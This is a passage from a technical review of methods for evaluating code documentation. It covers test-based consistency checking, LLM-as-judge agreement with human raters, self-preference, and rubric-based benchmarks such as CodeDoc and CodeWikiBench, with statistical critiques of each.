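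Among the 141 GPT-3.5 comments whose accuracy was clear, accurate comments had a significantly higher pass rate than inaccurate ones. The team excluded errors of intent and invented references from the remaining analysis because tests are not meant to catch them. The pass rate then ranked a random accurate comment above a random inaccurate one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper does not report a single pair of precision and recall values, but at one cut-off the method rejected 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones.

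If a third of 100 comments were inaccurate, that cut-off would reject about 34 comments, of which 15 would be inaccurate, a precision of about 44%. Filtering would lower the share of inaccurate comments from 33% to 27%, a modest improvement. The method is more useful for showing a developer what is wrong with a comment. In one case, a method returns null for an unknown column according to its comment, but the failing test showed that it throws an exception.

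Other failures had nothing to do with the comment. One set of tests needed a file that did not exist, so nearly all of them failed. Another comment described a method as deprecated and said it might disappear in a future version. The model invented the claim that calling the method would have no effect, and the test of that claim failed. The scoring method can tolerate some failures like these across many comments, but it cannot identify them individually.

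### Checking the tests with a second implementation

*CASCADE* generates tests from a function's documentation and runs them on the existing code. If any fail, a language model writes a new version of the function from the documentation and signature, without seeing the original body. The tool then checks the tests by running them on the new version.

| Existing code | New code | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
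| fails | passes | the documentation and the existing code probably disagree |
| fails | fails | the test is probably wrong, so the tool ignores it |
| passes | passes | no sign of a problem |
| passes | fails | the new code is probably wrong, so the tool reports nothing for this function |

A test that expects an error for "70000" fails on the existing parse_port. The same test passes on a new function written from Candidate A, because that function would raise an error, so the tool reports a mismatch. If the model had written a test that expected parse_port("80") to return 81, that test would fail on both versions and the tool would ignore it.

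For example, the documentation for startsWithAny in Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, described the method as case-insensitive, but the comparison is case-sensitive. The comparison happens in another method several calls away, so reading the function alone does not reveal the mistake. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini about it directly, the model usually said there was no inconsistency. A test with "HELLO World!" and "hell" exposes the mistake because the method returns false.

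The dataset contains 71 Java methods with documentation that developers later corrected, the 71 corrected versions, and 743 other methods from the same classes, whose documentation the researchers assumed to match the code. On the 142 paired examples, 15 of the tool's 17 reports were right (a precision of 0.88), but it missed most of the mistakes (a recall of 0.21).

The second implementation accounts for both figures. Using failed tests alone, the tool found 41 mistakes and raised 27 false alarms. The additional checks removed 25 of the false alarms, but also 26 of the correct reports. These checks were needed because many of the tests were bad. Of the average 8.4 tests the tool generated per function, about two failed on both versions of the code.

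Half of the documentation in the paired examples is wrong, far more than in a normal project. When the researchers lowered the share to 10%, precision fell to 0.39 while recall stayed at 0.21. The tool wrongly flags only about 4% of consistent functions, but at this share they outnumber inconsistent ones nine to one. Among 1,000 functions, 100 of them inconsistent, it would find about 21 real mismatches and raise about 34 false alarms. Its precision is still better than the 0.10 to 0.20 from asking GPT-4.1 mini directly at the same share.

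The results on live projects were similar, although the researchers mostly used an older model there. In nine Java, C# and Rust projects, the tool made 30 correct reports and 44 false ones, a precision of 41%. The researchers considered 17 of the 30 too minor to pass on. They reported the other 13, and 10 have since been fixed.

False alarms can pass the second check because the same model writes the tests and the new code. If the documentation is vague, both may contain the same wrong assumption, and the code will then pass the tests. Using a different model for each might help, but models trained on similar code could still produce the same wrong assumption.

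Low recall also means that a docstring the tool does not flag is only slightly more likely to be accurate. If 10% of a generator's docstrings are wrong, about 8% of the unflagged ones will still be wrong. The docstrings that the tool does flag are still worth investigating.

### What tests cannot check

Tests can check only what documentation says about the code's behaviour. No test can show why the developer of `parse_port` chose 8080 or whether a method will disappear in a future version. A claim that a function is "simple to use" is too vague to test. Kang and colleagues also note that verifying a statement about how a method is meant to be used may require asking the developer.

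A test can disprove a general statement but usually can't prove it. One input is enough to show that Candidate A is false. A developer would have to reason about the code to confirm that parse_port always returns a number from 1 to 65535 or the default, because no set of tests can cover every possible input.

A failed test also doesn't show whether the documentation or the code is at fault. In Bogus, a C# library that generates random data, *CASCADE* found a method that was documented as returning a random number between any two limits but crashed for some very large limits. The documentation described the intended behaviour, and the code had a bug.

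Omissions are harder still to detect, because the tests are based on what the documentation says. None of the three docstrings for parse_port mentions text that isn't a number, so a model that tests only their claims will never try text such as "kumquat". Occasionally a model finds an omission by assuming something that the documentation leaves out. In the Rust library RustQuant, the documentation said that a function sets a value but not what it returns. The generated tests checked for the new value and failed, because the function returns the difference between the new and old values. The developers then improved the documentation. Such assumptions also produce false alarms, so they are not a dependable way to measure completeness.

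Some documentation that covers more than individual functions is easy to test. Kang and colleagues suggest that the approach could extend to installation instructions, which are often commands that a program can run as written. For example, a job that ran the commands in pyflow's AGENTS.md file after every change would have exposed the outdated test path as soon as the tests moved.

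## Scores from language models without a reference

LLM judges are the most flexible automatic measure because they can score any text without a reference or code that runs. They can rate qualities that no test can check, such as whether a tutorial is clear or a design explanation is useful. DocAgent's helpfulness scores, for example, came from an LLM judge.

### What a judge receives and returns

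An LLM judge's prompt contains the code, the documentation, a scale and instructions. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, by Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, uses a typical one. It supplies a function and its comment, and asks for a mark from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on three qualities, with a reason for each mark:

- **Content adequacy:** how far the comment covers everything a reader could infer from the code.
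- **Conciseness:** how far it avoids unnecessary information.
- **Fluency and understandability:** how easy it is to read and understand.

None of the three criteria directly measures whether the comment is true. Content adequacy is closest to completeness, so a judge could give Candidate A for parse_port a lower score because of its false statement, but the definition doesn't require this.

Robinson and Kummerfeld tell the model that it is a professional software engineer and ask how strongly it agrees that the summary is accurate, with four possible answers. The model must write out its steps before answering, and its single answer is used as a score for overall quality. Deleting the one line of the prompt that contains the reference makes the measure reference-free.

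Other designs collect several scores. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (2024) has the model score one quality at a time in the role of a reviewer, the code's author, an editor or a systems analyst. In *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), Zhou, Kim and colleagues combine up to five strategies, such as scoring a text directly or rechecking a first score. Some of these strategies need a reference. A third design averages the scores of different models.

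A judge can also choose the better of two texts. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, found that judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the two texts swapped places. Crupi and colleagues had their judges score each text alone partly to avoid this problem.

### Agreement with people, with and without a reference

Robinson and Kummerfeld compared their judge, Claude 3 Opus, with human ratings from several earlier studies. On overall quality, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.47 when it was given a reference and 0.46 when it wasn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The table adds their results for specific qualities, including adequacy, which is roughly how much of the important content a summary conveys.

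| Human ratings | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (Roy and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy (Haque and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Adequacy (Haque and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Adequacy, Java (Gao and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Adequacy, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Giving the judge a reference helped on one dataset and hurt on another, so there is no clear case for including one. In machine translation, references usually help a judge. Two likely reasons for the difference are that the code already contains most of the information in a reference and that many references are poor. The judges remained reliable even on summaries with poor references, where the overlap and embedding measures failed.

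With a correlation of 0.46, the judge would pick the better of two summaries about 66% of the time, on the same assumptions as for the similarity measures. This may understate its ability, because the human ratings are noisy. Crupi and colleagues calculated an agreement between raters of only about 0.2 for adequacy in this dataset, which averages 2.73 ratings per summary. If the overall ratings are equally inconsistent, their averages have a reliability of about 0.41, and even a perfect judge could not exceed a correlation of about 0.64. The judge reached a correlation of 0.69 with the accuracy ratings from Haque and colleagues, which have many more scores per summary.

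Without a reference, this judge's scores correlated slightly negatively with summary length in the Roy dataset (−0.11), whereas judges in other fields often give long answers higher scores. It cost about 2.4 cents per summary, so scoring the 90,000 methods in Funcom's test portion would have cost about $2,160, compared with 18 cents for the best embedding. Robinson and Kummerfeld developed the prompt on Claude, which may partly explain their lower figures for GPT-4o (0.42 with a reference) and the open model OLMo-2 (0.36 without one).

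Wang and colleagues got a much worse result for code summaries. They scored 150 model responses by hand for each of three tasks and compared these scores with those from several judging methods. The best correlations were 0.81 for translating code between programming languages and 0.69 for writing code. For summaries, the best judging method reached only 0.26, while conventional measures reached 0.47. The exact figures are uncertain with 150 summaries, but the study gives reason not to assume that a judge that works on code will also work on documentation.

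### Which models judge well

Crupi and colleagues took 99 long Java functions and 99 long Python functions. Each function had its developer's summary and up to five more, written by GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and three sizes of CodeLlama, for a total of 1,163 summaries. Three people from a group of nine with master's degrees in computing rated each summary, and the same five models then judged them all.

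The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, like kappa, but works with any number of raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. For the models, alpha measures agreement with the median of the three human marks.

| Judge | Content adequacy (Java, Python) | Conciseness (Java, Python) | Fluency (Java, Python) |
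|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | −0.11, −0.10 | −0.40, −0.10 | −0.02, 0.03 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18, 0.17 | −0.23, −0.37 | 0.41, 0.25 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.40, 0.36 | 0.29, 0.44 |
| Human raters with each other | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.62, 0.56 |

Only GPT-4-turbo was a usable judge of content. The smallest CodeLlama model gave nearly every summary a 4 for content, so its scores carried almost no information. The team also tried three sizes of DeepSeek Coder, but these returned no judgment for more than half of the summaries.

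More detailed instructions did not make the weak judges reliable or consistently improve the strong one. When the prompt included the detailed guidelines that the human raters had used, GPT-4-turbo's agreement on content fell to 0.52 for Java and 0.55 for Python. Its agreement on conciseness in Python fell from 0.36 to 0.03. Asking it to reason step by step also had mixed effects.

### Newer models on the same summaries

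*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models agree with people better than GPT-4-turbo does, using the same summaries and prompt with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. It also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several judgments from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents score a text and then negotiate. SE-Jury is the later name for the ensemble by Zhou and colleagues.

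A median of three marks is less noisy than one person's mark, so a judge compared with the median has an easier task than two raters compared with each other. To make the human comparison fairer, He and colleagues held out each rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the other two. This median combined only two marks, and the human figures rose only slightly, for example from 0.81 to 0.84 for content in Java.

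| Judge | Content adequacy (Java, Python) | Conciseness (Java, Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out human rater | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.54 |
| GPT-4-turbo (recalculated) | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.45, 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59, 0.57 | 0.15, 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49, 0.54 | 0.24, 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 0.46 | −0.01, 0.21 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.57, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54, 0.57 | −0.19, −0.24 |

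The newer models matched human marks for content no better than GPT-4-turbo did, and all the judges matched them much less closely than a held-out person did. Combining judgments did not reliably improve the match. On a separate measure of closeness to the raters' marks for content, both systems that combined judgments scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4-mini on its own, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

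Newer models may still understand documentation better than older ones despite these figures, because alpha falls when a judge is consistently stricter than the raters, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order. The conciseness results for Java probably show this effect. The raters were generous, giving each writer, human or model, an average mark between 4.45 and 4.92, so a judge that uses more of the scale will disagree with them. By the measure of closeness, all three frontier models did worse than random marks drawn from the raters' distribution.

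The raters can also be wrong. Programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and Murali recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. If a strong model catches an error that the raters missed and gives the documentation a lower mark, its measured agreement with them goes down. Agreement with people is therefore a poor test of whether a model judges better than people do.

A judge that agrees with human ratings more closely than people do is not necessarily better. On the few summaries that got three different marks for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out rater's was about zero. But selecting summaries because the raters disagreed about them guarantees low agreement among those raters. When He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a human rater in the judge's place, using the other two raters to select the disputed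 summaries, that person showed a lead of about the same size.

### Self-preference

A model may give high marks to text that resembles its own. Robinson and Kummerfeld had Claude write comments for Java functions and then rate how well the code supported them. It gave 92.7% of its own comments the highest mark.

Nobody rated these comments by hand, so the top marks may have been correct. Kang and colleagues found errors in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments on Java methods. If Claude's comments were wrong as often, at least 13% of them wrongly received a top mark. But the two studies used different models and methods, so this figure only illustrates how large the problem could be.

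Evidence from the GPT models suggests that they don't favor summaries from their own model family. GPT-4o ranked the summaries from systems built on GPT-4 as the worst in one dataset. Crupi and colleagues compared each judge's marks for content with the human marks and found no significant self-preference in GPT-4-turbo. On Java, GPT-4-turbo overrated its own summaries by 0.13 points on average, the developers' by 0.29 and those of the smallest CodeLlama model by 0.63.

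However, the human raters had already given GPT-4-turbo's summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so the judge could have overrated them by 0.32 at most. Its average score closed 41% of the gap between the human average and 5 for its own summaries, 44% for GPT-3.5-turbo's, and 10% to 30% for the other writers'. This could indicate a mild preference for models from its own family, though scores near the top of a scale are hard to compare with scores in the middle. Self-preference is a plausible risk, but nobody has measured it well for documentation.

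### Separate scores for separate qualities

A team that wants to know whether its documentation is inaccurate or merely wordy needs scores for accuracy and concision that can differ from each other. Robinson and Kummerfeld had their judge rate three different statements and compared its answers with human ratings of three qualities.

| Statement in the prompt | Correlation with adequacy | With conciseness | With fluency |
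|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is accurate | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| It contains all the important information | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| It contains only necessary information | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Changing the question made little difference to the result. Answers to the third statement, which is about conciseness, matched human ratings of adequacy much better than human ratings of conciseness. They matched the conciseness ratings no better than the answers about accuracy did. The judge's explanations show why, since one criticised the summary for incorrect information and another for being too vague, even though the prompt asked about conciseness.

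Human raters also mix qualities together, as Haque and colleagues' ratings of accuracy and completeness showed, so they may account for some of the overlap in the table. But the judge's explanations gave unrelated reasons, which is direct evidence that it was not answering the question in the prompt.

The wording of a statement can matter more than the quality being scored. When Robinson and Kummerfeld changed "accurate" to "inaccurate" in the first statement, the correlation with adequacy dropped from 0.59 to 0.16. These tests used Claude 3 Opus, and a newer model may follow the question more closely. A quick check is to shorten a wordy but accurate text without removing facts, which should raise the conciseness score and leave the accuracy score unchanged.

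### Plausible statements and true ones

To judge whether documentation is accurate, a model has to compare it with the code. Crupi and colleagues tested the reverse task, asking models whether a function correctly implemented a description, and used test results to determine the right answers. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected more than half of the correct ones. GPT-4-turbo is an old model, so these rates are probably out of date.

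The reasons for the mistakes are more likely to last. The team examined a sample of wrong functions that the judges had accepted. In 37% of the cases, the judge missed a bug. In 32%, it lacked information about the surrounding code, such as an object the function needed. Another 27% had ambiguous descriptions. Results were similar for functions that used no outside code, so missing context was not the main cause of poor judging overall. Still, even a model that has learned to spot bugs better cannot check a fact that is missing from its prompt.

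Suppose a docstring for parse_port says that the default is 8080 "because the company's proxy listens there". The explanation is plausible because proxies commonly use port 8080, but a judge that receives only the function cannot tell whether it is true. The real reason may be recorded in a configuration file or the project's history, or not recorded anywhere. The generated comment on fixedInput in the study by Guelman and colleagues poses the same problem for judging completeness.

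Rewording the prompt does not give a language model the facts about a project that it lacks. Scores from Robinson and Kummerfeld's usual prompt had a correlation of 0.30 with Su and colleagues' ratings of whether a summary helps to explain why a method exists in its project. Two prompts that asked about this directly reached 0.29 and 0.23. A model that judges project-level documentation needs access to the repository and instructions to mark a claim as unverified when it finds no evidence.

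### A scheme with four judges and nine qualities

Averaging several judges seems a natural way to cancel out their individual faults. Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, had eight models write tutorial chapters about PyMedPhys, an open-source library for medical physics. Four judge models then scored each chapter from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. A formula turns these marks into one score:

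1. Average the four judges' marks for each quality.
2. Convert each average to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4.
3. For hallucination (invented content), subtract the result from 1 and double it.
4. Add the results using fixed weights. Accuracy, faithfulness and completeness share 0.55. Clarity, coherence and relevance share 0.30. Code examples and diagrams share 0.10, and hallucination has 0.05.
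5. Multiply by a length factor, which depends on the average number of words per section. It is 0.7 below 50 words, 0.8 from 50 to 99, 1.2 from 100 to 199, 1.0 from 200 to 299, and 0.9 from 300 upwards.
6. Multiply by 4 and add 1, to return to a scale from 1 to 5.

The last step doesn't achieve its aim. A perfect chapter gets 0.95 from the first eight qualities and 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 from hallucination, or 1.05 in total. With sections of 150 words, its final score is 1 + 4 × 1.05 × 1.2 = 6.04, which is above the maximum of 5.

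Length also affects the score more than invented content does. A chapter with a weighted total of 0.8 gets a final score of 1 + 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.56 if its sections average 99 words, and 4.84 if they average 100. One extra word per section therefore adds 1.28 points, while going from the worst hallucination mark to the best adds only 0.4 points before the length factor.

It is also unclear whether a high hallucination mark is good or bad. Step 3 treats it as bad. But in its discussion of the results, the paper criticises GPT-4.1 nano, which has the lowest mark (1.23), for inventing content. It describes the rates for the two Gemini models as moderate to low, although they have the highest marks (3.52 and 3.30). The paper's unweighted averages also count a high mark as good. If a low mark does mean more invention, step 3 rewards GPT-4.1 nano for inventing the most.

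The published scores do not settle which direction the hallucination mark runs. If weights are equal within each group, GPT-4.1 nano's marks give a total of about 0.75 after step 4. The paper calls this model's text too dense, and the lowest factor for dense text is 0.9, so its final score should be about 3.7. Reversing the hallucination mark would make it about 3.4, but the published score is 3.15.

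Ghrab and colleagues report no human validation and acknowledge the lack of expert review as a key limitation. They describe agreement among the judges as high but give no figure for it. The judges also come from the same four families as the models that wrote the documentation, but self-preference alone is unlikely to explain why Gemini won. The second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash led the best model from another family by 0.56 points on the unweighted average. A single Gemini judge would have had to inflate its marks by more than two points to produce that lead. All four judges could still share a bias, such as one toward confident prose, which averaging would not remove.

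### Agreement between models as evidence of truth

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries from several systems instead of using several judges. The code is in COBOL, an old business language whose surviving programs often lack documentation. Three systems summarise the same code, and a judge compares the summary from the system in use at Infosys, an IT services company, with each of the other two. For each pair, the judge states whether the summaries agree, gives a score from 0 to 10, and lists contradictions and missing details.

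The confidence score is the average of the two scores, with a disagreement counting as zero. The method is meant to subtract a further penalty when both comparisons end in disagreement, but the penalty as printed has no effect, because the average is already zero and the score cannot go lower.

The idea is that independent writers are unlikely to invent the same falsehood. This works less well for mistakes that are easy to make when reading the code. Three models could easily write that parse_port returns default for any bad input, and all be wrong about "kumquat". Agreement is also a poor test for shared omissions, so Colombo and colleagues use a separate prompt that gives a model the code and the summary and asks it to identify any code the summary leaves out and rate coverage from 1 to 5.

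### Testing a judge before relying on it

A language model judge should first be compared with human raters on the kind of text it will score, because results from a similar task are a poor guide. In the study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 nearly matched a held-out human rater at judging how well commit messages explain the reason for a change (0.75 against 0.78), but was far behind at judging how well they describe the change itself (0.41 against 0.65). A held-out comparison needs at least four raters per text, because holding out one of three leaves only two marks, and their median is still noisy. Publishing the individual marks allows others to recalculate the comparison.

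The sample must also be large enough. Han and colleagues based their correlation of 0.72 on 45 pairs of texts from Flask, NumPy and PyTorch. With a sample that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.84. Their judge's marks were 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than the human ones, which matters little for ranking generators but could affect which texts reach a fixed pass mark.

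Using a judge from a different family reduces the risk of self-preference. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to grade answers to questions that Claude Opus 4.6 generated. Han and colleagues repeated their scoring with a model from a second family and got the same ranking of documentation methods. This suggests that family bias did not determine the ranking, but two models can still miss the same errors.

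Planting errors directly tests whether a judge misses them, because the evaluator already knows the right answer. Crupi and colleagues did this with code, using functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had both correctly accepted. They made two new versions of each function, one with a small bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable. In Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy versions but also 36% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 functions were wrong, a judge with these rates would flag 97 of the wrong functions and 324 of the 900 correct ones.

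Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. The same model rejected only 65% of the Python functions that were wrong to begin with. Planted errors are therefore most useful when they imitate mistakes that generators make. Han and colleagues masked parts of documentation to see whether the scores fell, which tests for omissions but not for false statements.

For parse_port, an evaluator could make three versions of Candidate B. The first would change "use default" to "raise an error", the second would change 65535 to 65536, and the third would change "an integer" to "a whole number". The accuracy score should fall for the first two and stay the same for the third.

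## Rubrics drawn from standards, official documentation and code changes

An LLM judge's overall mark does not show what the judge rewarded. A rubric makes this explicit by replacing the model answer with a list of requirements, which documentation can meet in any wording. For parse_port, an evaluator who had read the code might write four requirements and prohibit one false statement:

| | Human reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
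|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the result as a port number | pass | pass | fail |
| Gives the permitted range, 1 to 65535 | fail | fail | pass |
| Explains that out-of-range numbers produce the default | pass | fail | pass |
| Warns that non-numeric text raises a ValueError | fail | fail | fail |
| Prohibited: describes an error for out-of-range numbers | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | 2/4 | 0/4 | 2/4 |

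Each pass adds a point and the prohibited statement subtracts one. Candidate A is false and scores zero here, although its BLEU score was 0.67. Candidate B ties with the human reference, which loses points for its own omissions.

These scores depend on who chose the requirements and why. Han and colleagues published CodeDoc, a documentation generator, in October 2026 and evaluated it against requirements from a formal standard and a style guide. CodeWikiBench takes its requirements from a project's official documentation, and DoGBench takes them from a change to the code.

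| | CodeDoc | CodeWikiBench | DoGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text scored | descriptions of functions and classes | repository wikis | changes to user documentation |
| Rubric | the same for every project | one per repository | one per change |
| Verdict | 1 to 5 on each quality | met or not met | pass or fail, with deductions |

### What the standard requires

CodeDoc's main source is ISO/IEC/IEEE 26514, an international standard for information that helps people use software. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers manuals and online help and has a section on API references, which tools often generate from docstrings.

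Many of its rules concern form, such as consistent layout and numbered steps, but it also requires documentation to be "minimal but complete" and to correctly describe how the relevant version of the software behaves. An API reference must give each parameter's type, role and permitted values, as well as error codes and exception conditions. If parse_port belonged to a public library, these rules would require its documentation to state the range and mention the ValueError.

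The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. To claim full conformance, a publisher must show that its documentation meets every requirement on quality, structure and format, although organisations may tailor the standard. Correctness is one of those requirements, so well-formatted but incorrect documentation does not conform. The standard leaves matters such as spelling and grammar to a style guide.

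Han and colleagues had GPT-5-mini extract possible criteria from the standard and from GitHub's style guide, then removed duplicates and tidied the wording by hand, leaving 14 dimensions from the standard and 12 from the style guide. The paper lists correctness and completeness among the standard's concerns, but the 14 dimensions include neither. They also omit the rules on parameters and exceptions.

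In one of the paper's examples, CodeDoc's description of the function setup_logger warns that calling it twice creates duplicate handlers and that opening the log file may raise an exception. Both warnings would be useful to a caller, but none of the 14 dimensions directly rewards them.

Some of the dimensions hardly apply to a function description. Legibility concerns font size and colour contrast, which a docstring does not have. Navigation, search and room for longer translations depend mostly on the software that displays the text.

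GitHub's *Style guide and content model* is also poorly suited to this use, because it was written to keep the articles on GitHub's own help site consistent. The rubric based on it includes criteria for titles of 60 to 80 characters, permissions in the form "People with [role] can [action]", and quick-start guides of preferably under 600 words. A docstring in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, could follow NumPy's conventions perfectly and still lose marks. A team that wants to measure standardisation should start with its own style guide, select the rules that apply to the text being evaluated, and check the mechanical ones with a linter.

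(The paper's reference for the standard gives the year 2018 and the title of a neighbouring standard, 26515. The dimensions closely follow the headings of 26514, so this is probably a slip.)

### The masking test

To check that the rubrics respond to quality, Han and colleagues randomly masked 20%, 40% or 60% of the content in official PyTorch documentation files larger than 20 KB. They then had GPT-5-mini score the intact and masked versions. Scores fell with each increase in masking under both rubrics. With heavy masking, they fell more under the rubric from the ISO standard.

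The judge's marks are therefore not arbitrary, but the test is weaker evidence that the rubrics measure quality. Random gaps make a text look broken even to someone who knows nothing about PyTorch. The judge's prompt also labels the lowest mark "Not Mention", so deleting the relevant text lowers the score.

Masking also creates omissions but no false statements. Deleting "or default if it is out of range" from the developer's docstring for parse_port would be a small example of masking. Replacing "default" with "raise an error" would instead produce Candidate A, which looks as complete as the original but is false. The test doesn't show whether the score would fall for Candidate A.

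CodeDoc's judge would probably miss a false statement in the documentation because it does not see the code. The published prompts contain only the document and the criteria, and the judge is told to consider nothing else. It could detect the error only if the statement contradicted something else in the document or the model's general knowledge.

Giving a judge the code is feasible on a large scale. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), three models wrote documents such as requirements and architecture descriptions for 1,000 repositories. For each document, the judge received a rubric and a representation of the repository to use as evidence. The judge also links each requirement to the parts of the architecture that implement it, then repeats the task with requirements from a random other repository as a control. If it found as many links the second time, it would be responding to plausible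 wording instead of a real connection.

### CodeDoc's results

Han and colleagues tested CodeDoc on ten Python repositories. They compared it with RepoAgent, an earlier documentation generator, and with a simple method that gives the model the whole source file. GPT-5-mini scored the results one dimension at a time.

| Method | ISO rubric | GitHub rubric |
|---|---|---|
| CodeDoc | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| RepoAgent | 3.24 | 3.35 |
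| Whole source file | 2.93 | 3.08 |

For the human check, three graduate students blindly rated 45 pairs of texts, one by CodeDoc and one by RepoAgent for each function. They rated CodeDoc higher, at 3.61 to 3.09. Their ratings produced the rank correlation of 0.72 between the judge and human raters, and their agreement with each other was moderate (kappa 0.51). They rated eight of the 14 ISO dimensions, none of which concerns truth, so the check supports the judge's use of those dimensions but cannot show that CodeDoc's descriptions are more accurate.

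A more serious objection is that CodeDoc writes its documentation to the same criteria that the judge uses to score that documentation. The writing model is given the criteria in its prompt. A judge then comments on the draft using those criteria, and the model revises it once. The whole-file method is given none, and RepoAgent was not built around them.

Han and colleagues give two replies. First, they say the masking test validates the rubric independently because it used PyTorch's documentation instead of CodeDoc's. But a rubric can be sensitive to missing text and still favour a writer who has seen the rubric. Second, they say any inflation affects all the methods equally because all are scored with the same rubric. This is unconvincing, because only CodeDoc's writer was told what the rubric rewards.

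Having the criteria in its prompt probably explains much of CodeDoc's lead over RepoAgent in the paper's experiment. With all dimensions of the ISO rubric scored in one conversation, CodeDoc averaged 3.73 and RepoAgent 3.18. Replacing CodeDoc's structured prompt with a simpler one that lacked the criteria lowered its average to 3.33 and cut its lead from 0.55 to 0.15, though some of the drop may come from the loss of a clear structure.

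Scoring a text against the standard its writer was given makes sense if the aim is to follow that standard. A company that wants its documentation to follow a style guide should give the writer that guide. But a high score doesn't show that the documentation is better in general. A fairer test would use criteria the writer had not seen. The researchers could have scored the texts written for the ISO standard with the GitHub rubric, but they scored each text only with the rubric it was written for.

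### Requirement trees from official documentation

CodeWikiBench builds a separate rubric for each repository from the documentation its developers maintain. Hoang and colleagues chose seven repositories, each in a different programming language. Three language models independently turned each project's documentation into a tree of requirements, and the final rubric combines their versions.

The upper levels of a tree are broad, and the lowest ones, called leaves, are specific. In the tree for RAGFlow, a system that answers questions from documents, one branch is "Document Processing Engine". A leaf below it is "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts". Three judge models search the generated wiki and decide whether it covers each leaf adequately, giving a 1 or a 0. The average of the three verdicts is the leaf's score. Every higher score is a weighted average of the scores directly below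 it:

S(n) = Σ w(c) × S(c) / Σ w(c)

Here n is an item in the tree, the sums cover its children c, and w(c) is the weight of each child, based on its importance. Suppose a branch has two leaves. All three judges accept the first, which has weight 2, and one judge accepts the second, which has weight 1. The branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1/3) / 3 = 0.78. If this branch has weight 3, and another branch with weight 1 scores 0, the wiki's total is 3 × 0.78 / 4 = 0.58, or 58%.

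The table compares CodeWiki with its commercial rival, DeepWiki.

| Repository | Language | CodeWiki | DeepWiki | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Python | 82.45% | 73.04% | +9.41 |
| Svelte | JavaScript | 71.96% | 68.51% | +3.45 |
| Puppeteer | TypeScript | 83.00% | 64.46% | +18.54 |
| ML-Agents | C# | 79.78% | 74.80% | +4.98 |
| Logstash | Java | 57.90% | 54.80% | +3.10 |
| Wazuh | C | 64.17% | 68.68% | −4.51 |
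| Electron | C++ | 42.30% | 44.10% | −1.80 |
| **Average** | | **68.79%** | **64.06%** | **+4.73** |

More than half of CodeWiki's total lead comes from Puppeteer. Without that repository, the average lead would be 2.4 points. A standard 95% confidence interval based on the seven differences runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the benchmark doesn't establish that CodeWiki would do better on other repositories.

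Hoang and colleagues also report an average deviation of 3.84 points for CodeWiki's scores. This reflects how much the three judges disagreed, so it doesn't account for the choice of repositories or mistakes in the rubric. The calculation also treats disagreements on different leaves as independent. If one judge is stricter throughout, the true uncertainty is larger.

### How reliable the trees are

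The rubrics are credible only if the three models produce similar trees. Hoang and colleagues report 73.65% semantic reliability and 70.84% structural reliability. The semantic figure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each requirement and the most similar one in another model's tree, not the percentage of requirements that matched. Different requirements for the same project may also have fairly similar embeddings because they share a subject.

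The structural figure compares the depth of the trees, the number of items and the distribution of weights. Two trees for unrelated programs would score 100% if all three matched. Comparing trees from different repositories would have shown how high both figures are when the requirements have nothing in common. The models can also agree on a poor requirement, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked the rubrics thoroughly by hand.

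The human pilot is too small to be conclusive. A business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer each compared the two systems' wikis for three repositories (OpenHands, Svelte and Puppeteer), with the code and official documentation available. They chose CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons. If each choice were a coin toss, a result at least this favourable to CodeWiki would occur about 9% of the time. CodeWiki also had the higher automatic score on all three repositories, so the pilot could not show whether people would prefer DeepWiki where the rubric scored it higher.

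### When the official documentation is incomplete

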